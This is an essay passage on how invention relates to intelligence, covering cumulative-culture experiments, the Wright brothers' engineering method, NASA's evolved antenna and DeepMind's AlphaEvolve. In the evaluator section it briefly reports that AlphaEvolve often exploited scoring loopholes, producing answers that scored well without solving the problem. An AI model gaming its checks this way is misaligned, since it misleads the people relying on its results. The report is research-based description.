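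Philosophers sympathetic to the Lyon group have objected to two of its bolder claims. The first is that only humans have technical reasoning. A wholly new mental mechanism in a single species would need a special evolutionary explanation, and it is simpler to suppose that people have more of something that other animals also have to some degree. The second is that cumulative technology can't arise without technical reasoning. The chains with shuffled earnings are a small counterexample, because their results improved even though reasoning was useless. These objections are compatible with the more modest claim that technical reasoning makes progress much faster.

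### Totem poles, robots and groups of six

How much faster depends on the technology. The wheel has only 20,736 settings and many of them are fairly good, so people can improve it a lot by trial and error. Most inventions have far more possible designs, nearly all of them useless, and some require earlier inventions. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, built a computer game with these features and gave 300 students 45 minutes to play it.

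Players started with six basic materials and could combine up to four at a time, with repeats allowed, which gave 209 possible combinations. A few combinations produced a new item, which players could use in further combinations. After four discoveries, there were 1,000 possible combinations. Players aimed to build a totem pole. This required logs, which required an axe and several other inventions, at least eight in all. Better logs required more inventions and scored more points.

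Some students played alone, while others could see what the rest of their group had discovered. Derex and Boyd also ran simple programs ("bots") that combined items at random.

| Players | Average score | Built a totem pole |
|---|---|---|
| Bots alone | 51 | 0% |
| Bots in groups of six | 99 | 0.004% |
| People alone | 181 | 18% |
| People in groups of six who saw others' inventions but not how to make them | 654 | 65% |
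| People in groups of three | 774 | 70% |
| People in groups of six, partially connected | 1,275 | 100% |
| People in groups of six, fully connected | 1,461 | 87% |

The table supports both sides of the dispute. A single person did better than a group of six bots, so random variation with copying is a poor substitute for thought when good combinations are rare. Sixty students playing alone tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations between them on their first turn, because they had similar ideas about which materials might go together. None of those first attempts worked, but the students' success rate improved as they learned what the items did.

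Yet students scored eight times as high in groups of six as they did alone, whereas sharing roughly doubled the bots' score. Individual reasoning and shared knowledge therefore strengthened each other. A good reasoner gets more out of other people's discoveries, and those discoveries give her more to reason about.

Part of the groups' advantage is extra work. Six people playing for 45 minutes put in a total of four and a half hours, and Derex and Boyd didn't test what one person could do if given that long. The comparison is fair as a model of societies, because a society with more inventors gets more attempts per year, but it doesn't show that six people do better than one person with six times as long to think.

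In the *partially connected* groups, the six players were divided into three pairs with limited contact, like neighbouring bands of hunter-gatherers. These groups had a somewhat lower average score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and every group built a totem pole. Derex and Boyd suggest that when all the players see each new item at once, they all start experimenting with it and neglect older materials, some of which still have undiscovered uses, whereas separate pairs explore different possibilities before they exchange results. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, reports that cumulative culture is more likely both in larger groups and in partially connected ones.

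### Whether larger populations invent more

Henrich has a mathematical argument for why numbers should matter even if nobody becomes more intelligent. Suppose that each generation has N learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Copying is hard, so the typical learner falls short of the model by an amount α. Results vary, however, and now and then a learner does better than the model, through a lucky mistake or a good idea. If β measures how much results vary, and they follow a certain lopsided bell curve, the expected change in the best skill from one generation to the next is

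β(ln N + 0.577) − α

If β is 1 and α is 5, the best skill falls by 2.1 units per generation with 10 learners, rises by 0.2 with 100, and rises by 2.5 with 1,000. It holds steady at about 83 learners. A smaller group gradually loses the technique, even though its members are as able as those of a larger group. A harder technique has a larger α and needs more people to sustain it. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument about the growth of whole economies.

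Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Aboriginal people, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors once made bone tools that later disappeared. Henrich argues that the isolated population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found support for the general idea. The societies with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

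The best-known objection came in 2016 from the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three colleagues in archaeology and anthropology. They pointed out that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly find no connection between population size and tool complexity. The environment seems to predict tool complexity better. People who would starve if a hunt failed make more elaborate equipment than people with plenty of alternatives. Vaesen and his colleagues also questioned the model's assumption that everyone learns from the best person in the population. In small societies children often learn crafts from their parents, and if each learner copies a parent, additional people elsewhere on the island make little difference.

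A correlation such as the one in the Pacific could also arise because better fishing tools feed larger populations. Defenders of the population argument answer that researchers have often failed to count the relevant people, who are all those a learner can observe, including trading partners and visitors from other groups. The size of a band or tribe may be a poor guide to that number.

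## The Wright brothers' aeroplane: understanding and method in engineering design

A large network of inventors may produce more than a small one, but its size doesn't explain why one member succeeds where the others fail. By 1900 the people who hoped to fly were reading the same few books, and several wrote to one another. Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, were the first to fly a powered aeroplane under a pilot's control. They had no high-school diplomas and spent roughly $1,000 of their own money. Their best-known rival, Samuel Langley, was a famous astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution and had $50,000 from the US War Department. His full-size machine crashed into the Potomac River both times his team tried to launch it, the second time on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

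*The Invention of the Airplane*, by the cognitive scientists Bradshaw and Lienert, compares the longest flights of 85 gliders and powered craft from 1809 to 1909. Of the 39 craft that inventors other than the Wrights tested up to 1906, only four flew farther than 300 feet (about 90 metres). The Wrights were making flights of 24 miles by 1905. Other inventors caught up only after 1906, when they could read how the Wrights' machine worked.

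### A kite and two disappointing gliders

The brothers began with control. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, had balanced his gliders by swinging his body. Wilbur thought this was too slow. He proposed twisting the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper side would lift more and roll the machine back to level. He successfully tested the idea in 1899 on a biplane kite five feet across.

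The first full-size glider followed in 1900. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), a talk Wilbur gave to engineers in Chicago, reports that the brothers expected it to carry a man in a wind of 21 miles per hour with its wings tilted at only 3 degrees. The glider needed a wind of about 25 miles per hour and a tilt of nearly 20 degrees. They had hoped to practise for hours by flying it as a kite with a pilot aboard, but ended the season with about two minutes of gliding.

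For 1901 the Wrights nearly doubled the wing area to 308 square feet and gave the wings the deeper curve that Lilienthal had used for his tables of lift. The new glider still produced "scarcely one-third" of the lift they had calculated. On the way home, Wilbur told Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years.

### What was wrong with the lift equation

Engineers of the time calculated lift as

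L = k × S × V² × C

where L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet and V is the speed of the wind in miles per hour. The coefficient k is the pressure, in pounds per square foot, that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a flat plate facing it squarely. The lift factor C is the fraction of that pressure that a particular wing turns into lift at a particular angle.

The usual value of k was 0.005. It came from John Smeaton, an engineer who designed windmills, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that people had accepted it for almost 150 years. For C the Wrights relied on Lilienthal, who gave 0.545 for a curved wing at 3 degrees. In a wind of 17 miles per hour, the 1901 glider should therefore have lifted

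0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 = 243 pounds

which would just have carried the glider and its pilot, who weighed 240 pounds together. In fact, such a wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds, at that angle.

The true value of k is about 0.0033 (NASA gives 0.00326). With that value, the prediction falls to 160 pounds, so the old coefficient overstated lift by about half. But a third of 243 pounds is about 80, so correcting the coefficient removes only half of the error.

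In his talk, Wilbur attributed the low lift to four causes. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20 per cent too large, Lilienthal's lift factor was nearly 50 per cent too large, and two stacked wings lifted less than a single wing of the same area. The first three would put the actual lift at about 42 per cent of the calculated figure (1/1.15² × 1/1.2 × 1/1.5), and the fourth would bring it closer to a third. His explanation therefore matched the overall shortfall, although he later revised parts of it.

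### Langley had the better number

Langley had measured k more than a decade earlier. From 1887 he tested flat plates on a whirling table, a pair of 30-foot arms that a steam engine swung round at up to 70 miles per hour. A spring recorded the air pressure on each plate. *Experiments in Aerodynamics* (1891) gives an average of 0.00166 for speeds in feet per second, which converts to about 0.0036 for miles per hour. Another of Langley's instruments gave about 0.0033. The Wrights therefore designed two gliders with an inaccurate value when a much better one was already in print, so knowledge of the coefficient can't be what separated them from Langley.

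The right coefficient was less obvious in 1901 than it is now. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had built gliders himself and corresponded regularly with the Wrights, applied the old coefficient to one of Lilienthal's reported glides (Chanute, 1901, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). He calculated a lift of 241 pounds, enough to carry Lilienthal and his glider, which together weighed 220. A coefficient of 0.0033 would have given about 160 pounds, too little to hold Lilienthal up. The old coefficient therefore seemed to work for the most experienced glider pilot in the world. Wilbur Wright admitted on 26 September that this puzzled him, because he knew that Langley and the US Weather Bureau had both measured about 0.0032 (Wright, 1901, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

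He then thought of a test that didn't depend on k at all. He mounted a curved surface and a flat plate two-thirds its size on a bicycle wheel lying on its side, the plate facing the wind squarely, so that the wind pushed them in opposite directions round the hub. When they balance,

k × S × V² × C = k × ⅔S × V²

and k, S and V² cancel. The curved surface must have a factor of two-thirds, whatever the wind speed and whatever the true coefficient. By Lilienthal's table it should have reached that value at 5 degrees. Wright reported to Chanute on 6 October that it took 18. The brothers had tried the wheel in a natural wind without much success, so they fixed it to the front of a bicycle and rode through nearly still air.

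### Fifty wings in three weeks

The wheel was too crude for small angles, so the Wrights used a fan to blow air through a square wooden trough containing a small vane with one flat blade and one curved blade. The vane's resting position showed how much less the curved blade had to tilt than the flat one to produce the same lift. The results encouraged them to build a larger wind tunnel with a balance that gave lift directly as a percentage of the pressure on a flat plate, so k again cancelled out. Wilbur expected to be able to use the balance to complete a table for one wing from 0 to 30 degrees in half an hour.

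The Wrights measured about fifty wing shapes in this tunnel in three weeks and found one far more efficient than the wings of their first two gliders. Comparing the same shapes at their earlier rate of one glider a year would have taken until the 1950s. They had almost no theory for choosing which shapes to try, so this part of the work was trial and error, but they could run each trial quickly and use it to answer a single question.

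The 1902 glider had long, narrow wings based on the tunnel results, and it lifted as the brothers had calculated, but its control still needed work. Twisting the wings swung the nose the wrong way, because the side with more lift also had more drag. Wilbur had concluded in his talk that gliders could safely do without tails, but the brothers now added a fixed vertical tail, which helped in some glides and made others worse. They then hinged the tail and linked it to the wing-twisting wires, which gave the pilot control about all three axes.

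To add power, the brothers needed an efficient propeller, but there was no adequate theory of how one worked in air. They treated the propeller as a wing that travels in a circle, with its lift pointing forwards, and went back to the wind tunnel to look for good blade shapes. *Flying bicycles (2005)*, an analysis of how the brothers thought, emphasizes this use of analogy, in which a mental model of one system helped them develop a theory of another. It also describes them as skilled at finding counterexamples to arguments.

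The Wrights' understanding still had large gaps. Culick (2003) points out in *The Wright Brothers* that they never wrote down the equations for an aircraft's rotation, so they couldn't work out how stable a design would be. He thinks this is probably why they mistakenly put the horizontal control surface in front of the wings, which helped make their aeroplane unstable. They flew it anyway because they had learned to control it by practice. As with the rolling wheel, they could improve the machine without fully understanding it, but here they used what they did understand to decide what to measure next.

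### Why separate tests shrink the search

Bradshaw and Lienert attribute the Wrights' success to how they searched. Most inventors designed a complete aircraft, took it outside and saw how far it flew. Chanute's glider of 1896 had six pairs of movable wings. He started with all six at the front, tried several other arrangements, and settled on five pairs at the front and one at the back. This version flew 82 feet, and 188 feet with an extra surface on top. Bradshaw and Lienert call this a search through *design space*, the set of all possible combinations of parts. They count 12,960,000 designs from nine features that early inventors varied, including the number, curve and span of the wings.

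The Wright brothers first asked what an aircraft has to do. Its wings must lift it, something must push it forwards, and the pilot must be able to control it. Engineers call this first step *functional decomposition*. The brothers then looked for a solution to each problem separately and combined the solutions. Bradshaw and Lienert call this approach a search through *function space*.

Suppose that lift, control and thrust each have ten possible solutions, and that only one of each ten is good enough. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 complete aircraft to test, but only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 separate solutions. Testing the solutions separately also makes failures more informative. Of the 1,000 aircraft, 27 have two good solutions and one bad one, but these crash too, so the inventor can't tell that he is nearly there. A wind tunnel test would have shown that his wing was fine. Even when a glider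 did fly, the distance depended partly on gusts, and no one could tell whether the second wing or the position of the tail had helped.

The reduction in testing depends on the functions being nearly independent. If every wing behaves differently with every control system, the inventor has to test all 100 pairs of wing and control, plus ten propellers, for a total of 110 tests, which is still far fewer than 1,000. If all three affect one another, the inventor has to test all 1,000 combinations.

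Lift and control did interact in 1901. The wings' deeper curve, meant to improve lift, also made the glider pitch so badly that the pilot needed the full power of the front rudder, when a quarter had been enough the year before. The brothers suspected that the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts, was moving backwards at small angles, not forwards as they had expected. To check, they took off the upper wing and flew it alone in winds of different strengths. In a light wind it pulled upwards on its cord, and in a strong wind it pulled downwards, as they would expect if the centre of pressure had moved behind the centre of gravity. They flattened the curve with wires, which restored the earlier control. Dividing the design into functions was imperfect, but it helped the brothers notice where the division failed.

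The figure of 12,960,000 overstates the difficulty of the rivals' task. It is based on counting every number of wings from 1 to 80 as a separate option, and nobody planned to try them all. An inventor who improves a design step by step tries only a few of the possible combinations. This works only if the inventor can tell which change helped, so the argument about feedback is stronger than the argument from the number of combinations.

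### Langley tested functions too

Bradshaw and Lienert accept that other factors may have mattered, and they consider teamwork, tight budgets, skill at building light structures, and an interest in gliding before adding an engine. They reject each as the explanation because other inventors shared it. Only the Wrights' attention to active control was unusual, but Bradshaw and Lienert consider it too specific to explain the new wings and propellers.

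By the same standard, though, Langley's work is a problem for their own explanation. He used separate instruments to measure the pressure on flat plates, the movement of the centre of pressure and the performance of propellers, ten years before the Wrights built a wind tunnel. He even wrote that the real obstacles to flight were guiding the machine and getting it safely up and down.

| | The Wrights | Langley |
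|---|---|---|
| Value of k | 0.005 until 1901, then 0.0033 | About 0.0036 from 1891 |
| Separate tests of lift | Bicycle wheel and wind tunnels | Whirling table |
| Separate tests of propellers | Wind tunnel | Whirling table |
| Tests of control with a pilot aboard | Three seasons of gliding | None before the 1903 launches |
| Construction | Built by the brothers | Built by workmen from blueprints |

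The clearest difference is in the row about control. Langley knew that guidance was a problem but put it off, and his pilot had never flown anything when the catapult launched him from the roof of a houseboat. Culick thinks persistent attention to stability and control is what set the brothers apart from other inventors. This is compatible with a modest version of Bradshaw and Lienert's view, in which splitting a problem into functions helps only if the inventor tests every function the machine needs, including the control that Langley left out.

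Control may not have been Langley's only problem. His supporters blamed the launching gear, and Bradshaw and Lienert remark that the craft his workmen built were often weak. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss rebuilt the machine and got it to take off from a lake. The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect* puts the flight at 150 feet in a little over three seconds. But Curtiss had changed the shape of the wings and several other things. The Smithsonian, which had an interest in its former head's reputation, eventually accepted Orville Wright's list of the differences as correct. The flight is therefore very weak evidence that the 1903 machine could have flown.

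### Whether anyone can learn to invent this way

Bradshaw and Lienert suggest that other inventors should work out what functions their device must perform and then search for each one separately. If the advice is good, part of inventive ability is a method that people can learn, as they learn long division. Two people with the same general intelligence might then differ greatly in what they invent because only one knows the method. The method would also be part of cumulative culture, since others can learn it once one person has discovered it.

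Dividing the problem correctly may take intelligence, but the Wrights didn't have to do all of this themselves. In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley separated lift from thrust, both of which a bird gets from flapping its wings. Bradshaw and Lienert acknowledge that he supplied this division a century before the Wrights. But every rival could read Cayley, and few worked as the Wrights did, and we don't know why the brothers worked that way.

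Wilbur's talk shows the limits of dividing a problem into parts. He sorted the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, then told the engineers that the first two were largely solved and that everything except balance was of minor importance. Later he reported that his wings had produced a third of the expected lift. He had listed the right problems but misjudged which one needed work, and he corrected the mistake by measuring. The rule "test each function separately" was not enough to suggest putting two surfaces on a bicycle wheel so that the unknown coefficient cancelled out. Someone had to understand the equation well enough to see that it would. So the method probably multiplies what a capable person can do but doesn't replace their ability.

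The historical evidence can't settle how much method and general intelligence each contributed. Nobody gave the Wrights, Langley or Chanute an intelligence test, so the brothers may have had both a better method and more general intelligence than their rivals. They are also a single success that researchers picked in hindsight. The Wrights differed from their rivals in many ways, and we can't tell from one success which differences mattered. Ruling out factors that some rivals shared doesn't help much, because a shared factor, such as building light, strong wings, may still have been necessary.

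The brothers also owed much to others. Lilienthal gave them the tables they corrected and the conviction that an inventor must learn to fly. They took the braced biplane from Chanute, who had adapted it from a type of railway bridge, and they set out their arguments in letters to him. Light petrol engines had recently become available. Culick writes that someone else would have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights had not. If he is right, their ability explains why the first aeroplane flew in 1903 and came from Dayton, but it does not explain why the aeroplane was invented.

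Comparisons of many designers are better evidence about method. In the 1990s the German researcher Gerd Fricke gave a small group of engineering designers the same assignment and recorded how each worked. Those who followed a reasonably logical but flexible procedure tended to produce good designs, whether or not they had studied a systematic method. Those who followed a procedure rigidly did worse, as did those who had hardly any. This supports the view that method matters, but gives less support to the view that it has to be taught in a course, because some designers did well without that training. Flexibility might also be a result of design ability rather than a cause of good designs.

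*Casting innovative aerospace design case studies in the parameter analysis framework* examines several innovative aircraft and spacecraft projects to find out how expert designers think. It observes that functional decomposition, the method most often taught to engineers, seems to come from logical reasoning. That method begins by breaking the main function into smaller ones. In parameter analysis, the alternative the paper uses, the designer repeatedly picks the most critical issue, works out a concept that deals with it, and evaluates the result. The Wrights' progress from control to lift to thrust fits both methods about equally well. As with Cox's eminent people, successful cases alone can't show which shared habits led to the success.

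Bradshaw and Lienert's one other example was speech recognition programs, which they expected to benefit from the same approach of listing the functions, then building and testing a module for each. Programmers worked that way for years, with separate modules for sounds, words and grammar. The best systems today are mostly single neural networks that learn the whole task at once. Training makes this possible because it calculates how much each of the network's internal settings contributed to an error. A glider inventor could never get that information from the length of a flight. Splitting a machine into functions is valuable when complete tests are expensive and reveal little, but much less valuable when a computer can run millions of them and learn from each.

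## Search programs that invent: evolved antennas and AlphaEvolve

When a computer can build and score millions of designs, inventing may take much less understanding than the Wright brothers had. At the extreme, the process that generates the designs has no understanding, and if it can still produce new ones that work, invention doesn't always require general intelligence.

### Natural selection

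Natural selection is the oldest process of this kind. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, partly because of random errors in copying genes. Differences that help an animal survive and breed become more common, and later generations add further differences. The process has no goal or foresight, yet it has produced wings, eyes with lenses and bat sonar.

Evolution has produced some designs that no engineer with foresight would choose. In a giraffe, the nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down to the chest, loops round an artery near the heart and returns up the neck, a detour of several metres. In the giraffe's fish ancestors, the route was direct. As necks grew longer, lengthening the nerve slightly was always a smaller change than rerouting it.

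Natural selection is also slow, because each test of a design takes an organism's lifetime. A computer can imitate the process and test a design in seconds or minutes.

### An antenna for three small satellites

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across. The shape of one antenna on each satellite came from an *evolutionary algorithm*, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and makes new candidates by randomly changing or combining the better ones. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

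Each candidate antenna was a set of instructions for building a wire. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length, and three others rotated the building direction about the x, y or z axis. This encoding made random changes useful because the changed instructions still described a wire, though usually one that worked less well as an antenna.

A simulator then calculated how much power each antenna would reflect back instead of transmitting, and its gain (the strength of its signal) in steps of 5 degrees. In the final version, the target at most angles was 2 decibels and the minimum was 0. For a gain of G, the penalty before weighting was

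- 0 if G was at least 2
- 2 − G if G was between 0 and 2
- 2 + 3 × (0 − G) if G was below 0

A gain of 1 therefore added a penalty of 1 point, and a gain of −1 added 5. Because the penalty was graded, the program could rank a bad antenna above a slightly worse one long before any candidate met the requirements.

NASA changed the satellites' orbit while the first evolved antenna was in testing, so the antenna now also had to send a signal straight up. The first design couldn't do this because of the symmetry of its four identical arms. The engineers restricted the search to designs made from a single unbranched wire, rewrote the scoring, and had a new prototype in less than a month.

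A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency, one contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna achieved 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the contractor's. Hornby, Lohn and Linden also ran an algorithm that encoded antennas as lists of numbers, and its best design beat the contractor's too. The success therefore didn't depend on one particular encoding, but a comparison with one contractor is weak evidence of how well engineers in general would have done.

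The antenna was a new design that worked, so the search invented something, though the program could only design antennas. But people chose the type of antenna, the encoding and the score. They also recognised that four symmetrical arms could never meet the new requirement. The program could not have changed the number of arms, because every change it made to an arm produced another antenna with four arms.

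### How AlphaEvolve works

Random changes are much less useful in ordinary computer code, because most of them produce a program that won't run. In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites programs instead. The laboratory followed it in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as a loop:

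1. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an *evaluator*, a procedure that runs any candidate and scores it automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its store and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, often on easy tests first so that bad candidates cost little.
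5. The new program and its scores go into the store, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve also keeps good programs of different kinds, because the store would soon fill with near-copies if the loop always chose the highest scorer as parent. Part of its method comes from "island" models, in which separate populations evolve with limited contact, much like the partially connected groups in Derex and Boyd's totem-pole game.

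FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, so each test can take hours. For mathematical problems, it usually evolves search programs, each of which gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

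### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that uses 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices.

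Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, though they note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Those methods could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, which is where the savings add up. An earlier DeepMind program had reached 47, but only in an arithmetic with just two numbers. Soon after the announcement, the mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers. Removing one multiplication in 49 saves only 2 per cent, so the result matters more as mathematics than as a way to speed up computers.

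AlphaEvolve's practical results came from Google's own computers. One program assigns jobs to machines in the data centres, and AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring each machine:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would use half of each scores −3. A job that would use half the processing capacity but a tenth of the memory gets a lower score, −5.8, so the rule avoids filling one resource while the other goes unused. On average it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. The search needed only simulator results showing that the rule helped, though an engineer can also see why it does.

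AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened total training time by 1 per cent. Its improvement to a chip design was less impressive, because other software independently found the same unnecessary bits.

In the same paper, AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 67 problems and noted that further research had already improved on some of the results announced in May.

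Rival programs soon did well on similar problems. An open-source program described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports that a single script, which kept no store of past programs, set ten new records for packing circles at a total cost of $28. Some problems evidently don't require most of AlphaEvolve's components.

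AlphaEvolve set further records in 2026. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reported in *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* that it raised the lower bounds on five *Ramsey numbers* by one each, including R(3,13) from 60 to 61. R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees either three who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of AI agents with formal checking to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, 2026).

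### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that human creativity works like natural selection. People produce varied ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. He called this *blind variation and selective retention*.

"Blind" does not mean that every idea is equally likely. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by three numbers from 0 to 1. The first, p, is the probability that a person thinks of it at the start. The idea's usefulness is u, and v is how well the person knows that usefulness in advance. He then defines

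sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

A standard repair with p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9 has a sightedness of 0.81 and a creativity of 0.01. An equally useful idea that is unlikely and untested, with p and v both 0.1, has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81. Creativity and sightedness are opposed largely because of how they are defined, so their opposition is not evidence about how inventors think.

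AlphaEvolve's proposals are only partly blind. It found the matrix method by making 15 successive changes to a search program, including a better optimisation routine, some random noise, and a penalty for numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers. Specialists in machine learning know such techniques well, so the changes were not random guesses. But nobody could have known which combination would reach 48 multiplications until the evaluator tested it.

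A search that keeps each useful step needs far fewer proposals than one that has to get every step right at once. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is a useful next step. Making 15 of these steps would take about 15 × 100 = 1,500 proposals for the first search and about 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, for the second.

The quality of the language model affects how often a proposal is useful. If that is its only effect, a weaker model should just need more attempts. The table shows what happened when researchers changed the model or how parents were selected in AlphaEvolve and in two similar programs, described in *X-evolve* (2025) and *ShinkaEvolve* (2025).

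| Source and problem | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues, matrix multiplication | Only a small model | Clearly worse for the same computing budget |
| Novikov and colleagues, matrices and sphere packing | Always started from the original program | Clearly worse on both |
| Georgiev and colleagues, an inequality | A model 15 to 30 times cheaper | Needed about twice as many calls |
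| Georgiev and colleagues, Nikodym sets | The cheaper model | Never found the most elaborate constructions |
| *X-evolve*, a graph problem | Six models of different sizes | Similar results from all but one, a small model with 8 billion parameters |
| *ShinkaEvolve*, circle packing | Random search instead of choosing parents by their scores | Poorest progress of the methods compared |

On the easier problems, extra attempts largely made up for a weaker model. The small model that failed in *X-evolve* often failed to format its code as instructed, so its poor results may have had little to do with mathematical ability. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding some proposals from a cheap model could work better than using the strong one alone, perhaps because the cheap model's ideas were more varied. But the result for Nikodym sets suggests that for some problems a weak model has almost no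 chance of making a useful proposal, so no practical number of attempts is enough.

None of these experiments replaced the language model with random edits, so they don't show how much better its proposals are than random ones. The benefit of the evolutionary loop is also less certain than the successes suggest. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving recommendation and ranking systems. None of the developers had compared their system with random search on an equal budget.

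Campbell accepted that inventors use knowledge, but he thought that the knowledge guiding their attempts came from earlier trial and error, as *The Principle of Blind Variation* explains. A language model fits this account fairly well, since it learned from code that people had written, tested and kept. But even if all knowledge came from blind trials, a search that starts with that knowledge is far quicker than one that starts without it.

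### What the evaluator has to do

More trials can make up for a less intelligent model when scoring is cheap, but a stronger model can save money when scoring is expensive, because it needs fewer trials. Suppose that a strong model needs 1,000 calls at $1 each and a weak one needs 2,000 calls at 5 cents each. If scoring is free, the strong model costs $1,000 and the weak one costs $100. If scoring each result costs $5, the totals are $6,000 for the strong model and $10,100 for the weak one.

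Time also limits these searches. At 100 seconds each, 10,000 tests take one processor about 12 days. If each test were a six-month animal experiment, running them one after another would take 5,000 years. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

The evaluator must also be reliable. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve often exploited loopholes. For example, if the evaluator checks that a function is positive only at certain points, the search may find a function that scores well but doesn't solve the problem because it dips below zero between those points.

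Scores that reward partial progress help too. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together, so the researchers scored the distances instead, which worked better and faster. Graded penalties also rewarded partial progress in the search for the ST5 antenna.

Results are much worse when the checking is unreliable. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes mathematical arguments in ordinary language, and another AI component checks them for mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, DeepMind ran it on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 answers the team could clearly assess, 137 were wrong and only 6.5 per cent were useful. A later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses a computer program to verify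 each proof. Zhang's (2026) *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* reports that it solved nine open problems. The two tests were not a controlled comparison, but a false proof that gets past an AI reader is unlikely to get past a proof-checking program.

### Where the intelligence is

People did much more for AlphaEvolve than write evaluators. External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems in the original paper and advised on how to state them. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

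AlphaEvolve could do better when told only that a better result was possible. The team asked it for small Nikodym sets, which are collections of points that satisfy a geometric condition in a finite plane of q² points. At first it found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but didn't explain how to build one. The program immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the stated size. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000. Inventors seldom know in advance that a solution exists, so a program tested on problems with known answers looks more inventive than it would be on open ones.

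The amount of human work varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months working out their goals, hidden constraints and rewards by trying things and looking at the results. The difference may depend on whether mathematicians have already stated the problem precisely.

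The psychologist Gabora (2013) objects to Campbell's theory on the grounds that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* did not compete like animals in one generation, because each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next. This objection doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve's loop, since the evaluator stays the same throughout a run. But the people running it change their standards between runs, much as Picasso did between sketches.

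The view that all the intelligence is in the people and the language model, and that the search is just their tool, fits AlphaEvolve better than the antenna. The antenna program had no language model, and its engineers neither knew the final shape nor worked it out. They understood what the antenna had to do, and the search found a shape that did it. The view fits natural selection even less well, because nobody supplied its problems, encoding or tests.

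These examples show that invention does not require general intelligence, unless the term covers any process that produces working designs in many environments. Natural selection might score quite well on a measure that counts only results, but it would score very poorly on Yudkowsky's or Chollet's measure, which accounts for resources or experience, because it has taken billions of years of trials.

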